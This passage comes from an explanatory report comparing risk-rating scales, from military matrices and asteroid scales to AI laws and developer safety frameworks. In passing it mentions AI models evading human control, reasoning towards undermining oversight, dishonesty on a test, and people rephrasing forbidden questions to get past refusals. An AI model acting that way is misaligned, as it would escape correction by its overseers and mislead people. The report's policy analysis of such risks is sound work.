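| American intelligence | 1–5% | 50,000 times as large |
| British intelligence | Above 0 to about 5% | 50,000 times as large |
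| Climate panel | Below 1% | 10,000 times as large |
| UK National Risk Register | Below 0.2% | 2,000 times as large |
| MIL-STD-882E | Below one in a million | The same |

For a tolerance of one in a billion, each figure in the last column would be 1,000 times larger.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, is the current edition of its public list of the most serious risks to the country. It places the risks on a five-by-five grid. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains the grid. Likelihood is the chance of an event within five years, or within two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. A 0.2 per cent chance in five years is about 1 in 2,500 per year.

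The register has three categories below 5 per cent, while British intelligence analysts have only one, "remote chance". Its labels can still confuse readers, because the guide calls a likelihood of 5–25 per cent "high", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* labels the same range "highly unlikely". Such a likelihood is high for a national disaster, even though it would be low for an everyday event.

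A hazard can exceed a strict numeric limit and still fall in the register's lowest category, which is below 0.2 per cent. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would fly 15,000 hours in five years, so a failure exactly at the limit would have a probability of about 1 in 67,000, or 0.0015 per cent, over that period. A failure 100 times as likely would have a probability of 0.15 per cent and still be in the lowest category.

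### Where the severity axis ends

Suppose a military system could have two kinds of accident over its life, each with a probability of 9 in 10 million. One would kill a single worker. The other would somehow kill all eight billion people on Earth. Under MIL-STD-882E, both accidents are catastrophic and improbable, so they fall in the same cell:

| Accident | Probability | Rating | Expected deaths |
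|---|---|---|---|
| Kills one person | 9 in 10 million | Medium | 0.0000009 |
| Kills eight billion people | 9 in 10 million | Medium | 7,200 |

A program manager could accept either risk. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single death would rate high and go to a top acquisition executive, even though its expected loss of 0.001 deaths is about seven million times smaller than the second accident's.

The figure of 7,200 is an average, and by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. The rating doesn't show that one of the accidents would end humanity. An official needs to know this to make a deliberate choice to ignore such a small probability, which some people may think is reasonable.

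A numeric tolerance doesn't automatically solve the problem. If the limit is one in a million for any fatal accident, both accidents meet it, so the limit has to become stricter as the harm grows. If it allowed the same expected loss of one-millionth of a death in both cases, the probability of killing eight billion people could be no higher than about 1 in 8,000 trillion, and nobody could show that a system met that limit.

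The UK register would separate these two accidents, because its "moderate" category alone extends to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But its top category, "catastrophic", has no stated upper limit, so a disaster that killed 100,000 people and one that killed everyone in the country would both score 5 for impact.

The UK government also leaves out the most extreme harms before placing risks on the grid. Each entry describes a reasonable worst case, which the government defines as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The entry for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen assumes that up to half the population has symptoms, and gives this scenario a 5–25 per cent chance. A rarer and much deadlier pandemic has no separate entry. Excluding these extremes is sensible for deciding how large a stockpile to keep, but it makes the grid a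 poor guide to the worst that could happen. The government analyses slow-moving risks, including climate change and the evolving impact of AI, separately.

### The Torino scale

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist, developed the Torino scale to tell the public how seriously to take a possible asteroid impact. It combines the probability and energy of the impact into a whole number from 0 to 10. Level 0 means no hazard, and level 1 means a routine discovery that is no cause for public concern. An asteroid that could cause local damage reaches level 3 when its chance of impact is at least 1 per cent. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen. LSU Law's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* describes level 10 as a global climatic catastrophe that may threaten civilisation.

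The scale puts an object at level 0 if its chance of impact is below a threshold, which is lower for larger objects. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat*, Binzel said the threshold is 1 in 1,000 for objects less than about 100 metres across. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for early images of the asteroid of that name, reports that another asteroid, roughly 100 metres across, reached level 1 with a peak probability of 1 in 8,300.

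*Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) explains why specialists needed an alternative to the Torino scale. That scale gives the same score to an impact in 90 days and one in 90 years, and it doesn't cover impacts more than 100 years away. Like a matrix, it can group very different impacts together and separate nearly identical ones. Compared with expected energy, it also gives too little weight to very large impacts and too much to small ones. Chesley and colleagues accept that its simplicity makes it better for informing the public.

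### The Palermo scale

Their alternative, the Palermo scale, compares an asteroid with the background risk, which is the chance that any object would hit Earth with at least as much energy before the same date:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [p / (f × T)]

Here p is the asteroid's probability of impact, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and f is the background frequency per year. Chesley and colleagues estimate this frequency from the energy E, in megatons of TNT:

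f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

A value of 0 means the impact is as likely as a background impact in the same period. A value of −2 means it is 1 per cent as likely, and +2 means 100 times as likely. The scale has no lowest category, and one possible asteroid impact in the 2002 paper is rated −11.22.

The formula can separate hazards like the two military accidents. Suppose two asteroids each have a 9 in 10 million chance of hitting Earth in ten years' time. If one has an energy of 7.1 megatons, enough to devastate a city, its Palermo value would be −4.8. If the other has an energy of 100 million megatons, roughly that of the impact that ended the dinosaurs, its value would be +0.9.

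### Asteroid 2024 YR4 on both scales

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, according to the *Final Notification* (2025) from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN).

Asteroid 2024 YR4's Palermo value peaked at −0.2. On 18 February 2025, 7.8 years before the possible impact, the estimated probability of impact was 3.1 per cent, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). For a 50-metre asteroid with an energy of 7.1 megatons, the background frequency is about 0.0063 per year, or 0.049 over the 7.8 years. Dividing 0.031 by 0.049 gives 0.63, and the base-10 logarithm of 0.63 is −0.2. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) gives the same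 peak value.

The table applies this calculation to other dates:

| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact | Torino level | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | About 0.5% | 1 | −1.0 |
| 27 January | 1.2% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | −0.2 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 | −0.5 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 | −1.2 |
| 23 February | 0.004% | 0 | −3.1 |

The probability rose because astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid could be in 2032. If Earth takes up 1 per cent of the possible positions, and new observations rule out half of them but not Earth, Earth takes up 2 per cent of those left. The probability keeps rising until an observation rules out most of the positions that lead to a collision. About 60 earlier asteroids had reached level 1, and ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) reports that all of them later dropped to 0. Observations by the James Webb Space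 Telescope in February 2026 then ruled out any impact by 2024 YR4 for the next 100 years, according to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026).

The Torino level jumped from 1 to 3 when the probability roughly doubled in January, but stayed the same when the probability halved on 19 February. The 1 per cent boundary mattered to the astronomers because the warning network would also notify governments at that point. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) describes how three centres compared their calculations beforehand. They accepted small differences but agreed that their estimates should all cross 1 per cent at the same time, which happened on 27 January.

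The two scales can also rank the seriousness of two asteroids in opposite order. In 2002, the asteroid 2002 NT7 reached a Palermo value of +0.18 but only level 1 on the Torino scale. The asteroid 2024 YR4 had a lower Palermo value but a higher Torino level.

#### An uncertain background

A Palermo value depends on a rough estimate of how often asteroids hit Earth, so it is less exact than it looks. The 2002 formula implies an impact at least as large as 2024 YR4's every 160 years or so. ESA said "every few centuries" in its March newsletter. Farnocchia, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave an average of about 5,000 years. With Farnocchia's figure, the asteroid's peak value would have been +1.3 instead of −0.2, making it about 20 times as threatening as the background rather than somewhat less threatening. The formula is public, so anyone can check how much this assumption matters.

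Chesley and colleagues say that an impact probability calculated from an orbit may also be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though the error is usually much smaller. A tenfold error would shift the Palermo value by one point.

A risk can also have a low Palermo value without being small in absolute terms. Chesley and colleagues consider Eros, a large asteroid with perhaps a one in a million chance of hitting Earth around a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 megatons, about 700 times that of 2024 YR4 at its peak, but its Palermo value is only −3.9 because background impacts over a million years would pose a much greater threat. The scale helps astronomers decide what to observe next, but it doesn't set how much risk to accept. A new technology also has no natural background rate to compare its risk with.

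### Scales for global catastrophes

In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a scale, modelled on the Torino scale, for many kinds of global disaster. Its six colours depend mainly on the probability of a disaster over the next century, but assessors can adjust the colour for severity and other factors. Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red, full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics and supervolcanoes yellow, and asteroids green.

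A scale like this lets a government compare disasters that would all be "catastrophic" on an ordinary matrix. But a single colour still doesn't show how much of the rating comes from a disaster's probability and how much from its severity. The scale also puts estimates of very different quality side by side. Astronomers can calculate asteroid risks from orbits and craters, while estimates of AI risk depend largely on expert opinion. Two disasters may therefore have different colours even when the difference between their estimated risks is smaller than the uncertainty about either one.

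### Adding categories

A designer could instead extend both axes of an ordinary matrix with tenfold steps. Ten severity categories would cover everything from one death to eight billion, and nine likelihood categories would reach down to one in a billion. The two military accidents would share a likelihood category but have severity ranks of 1 and 10. If assessors added the ranks, the scores would be nine points apart, correctly matching a difference of around a billionfold. Designers could also extend existing scales. Each likelihood category in the UK register is roughly five times as likely as the one below it, so adding five categories at the bottom would take the scale below one in a million, and adding nine would take it to about one in a billion.

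If the severity axis counts deaths among people alive today, it has a natural upper end at the world's population, about eight billion. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent may consider extinction much worse than eight billion deaths. They would need to add a further category for it and decide how much worse it is.

A matrix with 90 cells would be hard to read. Sutherland and colleagues found in their flood experiments that people did best with labels that rose as fast as the quantities. Here, those labels would run from 1 to a billion. Powers of ten would be shorter, but the researchers cite research in which people had particular trouble with negative powers, such as 10⁻⁴.

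### Telling one in 10,000 from one in a million

Extra categories help only if assessors can choose between them. Accident records are rarely long enough for this because, as with the loading ramp's valve and its 300 tests, showing that a failure is rare takes many trials without one. Showing with the same confidence as in the valve tests that a machine's yearly probability of a fatal failure is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 machine-years with no fatal failures, and showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about three million. No such record can exist for a disaster that would kill everyone, because there is only one Earth, and anyone alive to study its history will find that humanity has survived so far.

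Assessors can sometimes calculate a small probability from other evidence, as astronomers do with orbits and aviation engineers do with the failure rates of parts. For a new hazard without such evidence, they must rely on judgement, and nobody has shown that people can judge probabilities this small. The forecasting tournament that Friedman and colleagues analysed had 380 questions. If every event had a true probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that even one happened would be about 4 per cent. A forecaster who always said 1 in 10,000 would almost certainly get nearly the same score as one who always said one in a million.

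Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake. Suppose an engineer calculates a probability of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation leaves out something important, in which case the true probability is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about one in a million, 1,000 times the calculated figure. This problem affects numeric tolerances as much as categories.

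A wide lowest category can be an honest choice, because if the evidence shows only that a disaster has a probability below 1 in 10,000, placing it in a narrower category would be guesswork. But officials may treat everything in the lowest category as negligible. For a disaster that would kill eight billion people, a probability in the UK register's lowest category could mean an expected loss of anywhere from almost zero to 16 million deaths.

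An assessor who can't narrow this down could report the upper limit and the harm together, for example "below 0.2 per cent in five years, with up to eight billion deaths". Officials could then ask what evidence would lower the limit. For 2024 YR4, that evidence was more telescope observations. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the largest telescopes on the ground made most of the observations that ruled out the 2032 impact.

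## What do AI laws, codes and standards ask for?

The main AI laws, codes and standards ask developers to consider how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, but none sets a maximum probability. Legislators have put numbers on deaths, property damage, company revenue and the computing power used to train a model. They have either described likelihood in words or let each developer choose between words and numbers.

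### How a developer may state a risk under the European Code

The EU's AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The consultancy Emergo by UL quotes the definition of this term, which covers risks specific to highly capable models that have a significant impact on the EU market, either through their reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, security or society. "Reasonably foreseeable" is open to interpretation and doesn't correspond to any probability.

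The Act does use a number to decide which models face these duties. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice on safety assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

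The European Commission released that code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to identify each systemic risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable before they put a model on the market. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process.

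The analysis must include an estimate of "the probability and severity of harm". Companies may express it as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and may use words, categories or numbers. The Code gives three examples:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"
- a matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

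The score in words has the same weakness as the swimming pool's score of 5, because a reader can't tell a likely nuisance from an unlikely disaster. The matrix in words distinguishes them, but the Code doesn't define "unlikely". Officials comparing two companies' reports could therefore see the same word where one company means a 40 per cent chance, following the American intelligence scale, and the other means 1 per cent, following the climate panel's.

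Signatories must also use "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, which could gradually push companies towards numeric estimates. If several companies produced credible probability distributions for cyberattacks, the Commission could argue that a rating of "moderate" with no number no longer met the standard. But a company would have a good reply, because the Code explicitly lists such a rating as an acceptable format.

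### Tiers, acceptance criteria and safety margins

Signatories define risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers are based on what a model can do, and may also include the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A company might set one tier at helping a biology graduate repeat a published experiment with a dangerous virus, and a higher one at helping an expert design a new virus. Tests could show which of these tiers, called capability thresholds, a model has reached without anyone estimating how likely an attack is.

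A company may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks that the Code singles out. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company therefore can't replace its tiers for biological weapons with a numeric tolerance, but it can add one to them.

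The company must explain how it uses its tiers and why this makes the risk acceptable. It must take its estimates of probability and severity into account, but the Code has no rule for how they should affect the decision. Two companies could both rate the same risk "unlikely" in probability and "high" in severity, and one could accept it while the other refused.

Signatories must also judge whether the overall risk from a model is acceptable, which is hard to do with words. Suppose a model poses four independent risks, each rated "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale. The chance that at least one of the harms occurs is about 4 per cent if each has a probability of 1 per cent, and about 34 per cent if each has a probability of 10 per cent. A company that has only these four ratings can't tell which overall risk it is accepting.

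Finally, the Code requires the decision to include an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't set its size. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people getting round the safeguards. It should also allow for how accurate similar assessments have been.

With a numeric tolerance, a company could calculate its safety margin. If its limit were 1 in 10,000 per year and its past estimates had been up to five times too low, it could require an estimate below 1 in 50,000. With tiers, it might believe that serious danger begins when a model passes 60 per cent of the tasks in a biology test, and add safeguards at 40 per cent. That leaves a margin of 20 percentage points, but nobody knows how much this reduces the probability of an attack. With a purely verbal scale, the company could only require a lower category, and the size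 of that margin would be undefined.

None of these rules imposes a numeric limit on risk. They are stricter than the US military standard, MIL-STD-882E, in one respect, because a company may not go ahead with a risk it has judged unacceptable, whereas the military standard lets a senior official accept a high risk. But the company decides what counts as unacceptable, and it can revise its criteria if it records how and why it did so.

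For each risk with tiers, the Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could later check a company's judgement by scoring these forecasts, much as Taggart and Wilke score weather warnings. The scores would measure how well a company predicts what its models can do, not how well it predicts harm.

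### Who sees the European estimates

For each model, signatories send the AI Office a report with risk estimates, test results and a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable. They must include the conditions under which that case would fail. For example, a company might write that its case assumes users can't remove the model's safeguards. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

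The public sees less than the AI Office does. Companies must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a "high level". A company could therefore give the AI Office a probability distribution and tell the public only that the risk is moderate.

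### Numbers for deaths and words for likelihood

American state laws are much more precise about severity. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two results:

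- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The New York State Senate's text of the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition almost word for word.

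Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material". These three invented risks from an AI model show how much depends on them:

| Risk | Probability per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 40 | 4 | No, too few deaths |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 | Only if "foreseeable and material" |
| C | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 | Only if "foreseeable and material" |

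All three are foreseeable in the sense that someone has thought of them. If "material" means reasonably likely, the law probably doesn't cover C, but if it means important enough to affect a decision, the case for covering C is the strongest of the three. The second meaning depends on severity, so two lawyers who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether the law covers C.

The severity line also has familiar problems. It has no categories above it, so 51 deaths and eight billion deaths both count as catastrophic. Whether harm crosses the line also depends on how an assessor divides it up, as with the fuel leaks in Cox's example. A model that helped to cause ten separate attacks with 40 deaths each would apparently fall outside the definition, despite the 400 deaths in total.

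New York has changed both its severity and its likelihood wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the original act covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the earlier bill also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. An intelligence analyst would take "probable" to mean more than 50 per cent likely. Lawyers may use the word more loosely, but the phrase could have excluded most of the AI disasters people worry about, because few expect any single model to cause one. The new wording, "foreseeable and material", can cover much less likely events.

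### Limits that developers write for themselves

Both states let the developer set the limit. A large developer must publish a framework that covers how it defines its thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Neither the thresholds nor the judgement has to include a probability. The developer must follow its framework. In New York, a company that doesn't faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

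This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. The state's attorney general would find it much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to keep the risk "low" than a promise to keep the yearly probability of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, which sets a definite limit to check. A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

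When large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The laws don't prescribe a format, so a developer could report the result in a single word. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer published a figure of 1 in 10,000 when its own staff had estimated 1 in 100, the contradiction would be obvious, whereas "low" might describe either figure. The laws protect statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest numeric estimate that turned out to be wrong should not lead to a penalty, though a cautious legal department may still prefer to publish "low".

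Large developers also assess the risks of using their models internally. In both states they send the government a summary, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records law, so outside researchers can't compare them with what the company tells the public.

### What NIST, ISO and IEC advise

Developers looking for a method often turn to general standards. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from 2023, asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, but deliberately does not prescribe a risk tolerance. NIST's accompanying playbook describes multiplying impact by likelihood, or combining them qualitatively, then placing the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. As with the New Zealand matrix, the product has a clear meaning only if the numbers measure how large and how likely an impact is, rather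 than just ranking it.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts ISO's general risk guidance for AI. It lets an organisation rate likelihood on a qualitative or quantitative scale and choose its own criteria for accepting a risk. An organisation can consult IEC 31010 for particular techniques, such as matrices.

The 2019 edition of IEC 31010 is frank about what can go wrong with a matrix. Its list of limitations includes most of the problems that researchers have found:

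- Different people often give the same risk very different ratings, which leaves the matrix open to manipulation.
- Users must pick one consequence for each risk, even when many are possible.
- A well-calibrated matrix needs very low likelihood levels, which people find hard to picture.
- Nobody can add the ratings together, so it is unclear how many low risks equal a medium one.
- The rating depends on how finely the assessor divides a risk into scenarios.

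An assessor can describe the same AI danger in many ways, and the choice can change its rating. Suppose there is a 1.5 per cent chance that someone deliberately uses a model to cause an epidemic within two years, the period that the UK National Risk Register uses for malicious acts. On the register's scale, this belongs in the third of five likelihood categories. If the assessor lists ten equally likely pathogens separately, each has a probability of about 0.15 per cent and falls into the lowest category. IEC 31010 advises organisations to settle how they group scenarios before they rate them. The European Code's rule about overall risk partly guards against this splitting, but only if the company can add the scenarios up.

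### Europe's planned standard on AI risk management

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must judge the remaining risk acceptable and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. These thresholds come closer to a numeric tolerance than anything in the Code, but the provider chooses them and may apply them to an error rate instead of a harm. For example, a company could require its software to wrongly reject no more than 2 per cent of qualified applicants without estimating how many people this would hurt.

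CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard, prEN 18228, to explain how providers should manage these risks. If the Commission approves it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The drafters couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 23894, because it covers risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The work ran past its 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 the two bodies adopted special measures to finish the main AI standards by the end of 2026.

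### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Severity | Likelihood | Who sets the limit | Must the estimate be public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Words or numbers | Words or numbers | The developer, who must justify it to the AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer | A summary |
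| New York RAISE Act | The same as California | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer | A summary |
| NIST framework | Words or numbers | Words or numbers | The organisation | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Words or numbers | Words or numbers | The organisation | No |

In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the limit. AI regulators would find this hard to copy at present, because AI developers have no equivalent of the part failure rates that aviation engineers rely on. A regulator could still define the words in its own law, or require companies to attach a numeric range to each word they use. Neither step would need better data than companies already use to choose the word.

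### Enforcement and guidance up to October 2026

The AI Act's original timetable allowed the Commission to start fining providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. Companies can get practical guidance from a sample safety framework published by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The framework draws mainly on the Code, and its section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable includes example wording and placeholders for companies to fill in.

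SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The state must start publishing reports on safety incidents from 1 January 2027, but the information will be anonymous and combined across companies, so readers won't be able to check one developer's risk estimates against its own record. California must also review some of the law's definitions every year, including those that determine which models and companies it covers. The definition of "catastrophic risk" is not one of them, so the annual review need not consider what "foreseeable and material" means in that definition.

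New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run it, and the act authorizes rulemaking, so more detailed guidance may follow. Illinois's law takes effect the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to the other two.

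Illinois goes further by requiring an independent auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can readily confirm that a company ran the tests it promised. But if the company also promised to release only models with "low" risk, the auditor will have to ask what probability "low" means, and the company may not have set one.

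## How do AI developers grade risk in their frameworks and reports?

Most leading AI developers grade a model by what it can do and attach safeguards to each grade. Anthropic also gives an overall rating, such as "very low", to the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each raised a grade, and neither gave a probability of catastrophe when announcing the change.

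### Three kinds of grade

| Practice | What the grade describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity–likelihood matrix | How bad and how probable one harm is | "Probability: unlikely", "impact: high" |
| Capability level | What a model can do | OpenAI's "Critical" |
| Overall verbal rating | The developer's judgement of a whole class of risk | Anthropic's "very low" |

Suppose a model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. Its capability level is the same whether ten vetted scientists or ten million strangers can use it. On a matrix, the likelihood of an attack should be far higher in the second case.

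The EU's code of practice allows developers to use matrices, but ratings of this kind seldom appear in their public frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies, including NVIDIA, Amazon and Microsoft, and found that none published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how a disaster might happen. Meta, for example, describes an AI system that breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help. Scenarios like this could be entered in a matrix once someone had rated them.

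### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability. The current version dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI still used its definitions in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), this version stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk, which left two levels:

| Capability | High | Critical |
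|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
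| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the model needs safeguards during development too. If OpenAI hasn't yet specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, it must halt further development.

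OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gives no comparable number for likelihood. It says that a High biological capability would lead to a "significantly increased" likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks. If the yearly chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000 without the model, this phrase could describe a rise to 1 in 500 or to 1 in 10. OpenAI also doesn't specify how much of that increase safeguards must remove to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

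Likelihood has only a small role in choosing which capabilities to track. OpenAI asks whether a harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means that someone can identify a causal pathway to the harm. A pathway would meet that definition whether its chance of leading to the harm was one in ten or one in a billion.

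#### A second framework with a lower line for harm

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. The framework grades cyber, weapons and loss-of-control capabilities in three tiers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

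The new framework defines harm very differently, however. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These figures are at least 20 times lower for deaths and 100 times lower for damage than in the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from a maximum probability of harm, the lower figures should have made the thresholds stricter, because a model is more likely to help kill 51 people than to help kill thousands. OpenAI kept the thresholds the same. It could reasonably reply that the same ability is the best available warning sign for both sizes of disaster, but then the levels don't measure the size of the risk.

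OpenAI also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its framework doesn't include the estimates. The framework says OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, without giving a probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It added one for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, from 22 September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

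"Expected harm" suggests an expected loss, so this definition comes closer to a measure of risk than OpenAI's levels do. But the announcement gives no number for "severe scale", so two assessors could agree that a model would sway 1 per cent of voters in a close election but disagree about whether it had reached the level.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, describes Google DeepMind's other levels. For AI research, one level applies when a model speeds up progress substantially beyond historical rates, and another when it can do all the work of a research team. Two exploratory levels cover models that might reason their way towards undermining human control. The first requires automated monitoring, and the company was still working out what the second should require.

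Meta first identifies possible disasters, then the capabilities that could lead to them. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Experts describe scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe in each area, and Meta grades a model "critical", "high" or "moderate or lower" depending on how much it would contribute to any of them.

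According to the Future of Life Institute, the July 2025 version of Meta's framework classed a model as critical if it could "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario. The test in the second version is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. If a Meta model and a competitor's model would each cut the time a terrorist group needs to build a weapon from five years to one, Meta's model would contribute substantially but not uniquely. The new wording therefore makes a grade depend less on what other companies have already released.

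Meta assesses each model before and after adding safeguards, much as the American military standard records an initial and a target risk for a hazard. Both also assign decisions to named officials, but under the military standard, more senior officials decide on higher-rated risks. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the initial grade, and one of them decides whether to approve the model's release.

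xAI's framework of August 2025 had numeric thresholds. The company undertook to keep its models' answer rate on restricted biology and chemistry questions below 1 in 20, and their rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK below 1 in 2. These numbers limit test results, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they are not tied to any threat scenario. If each rephrasing of a forbidden question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. To turn this into a probability of harm, xAI would need to estimate how many people would try and what they could do with the answers.

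A company can also change its own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. xAI's Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

### What "cannot rule out" means

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stresses that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified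 Astra as Critical.

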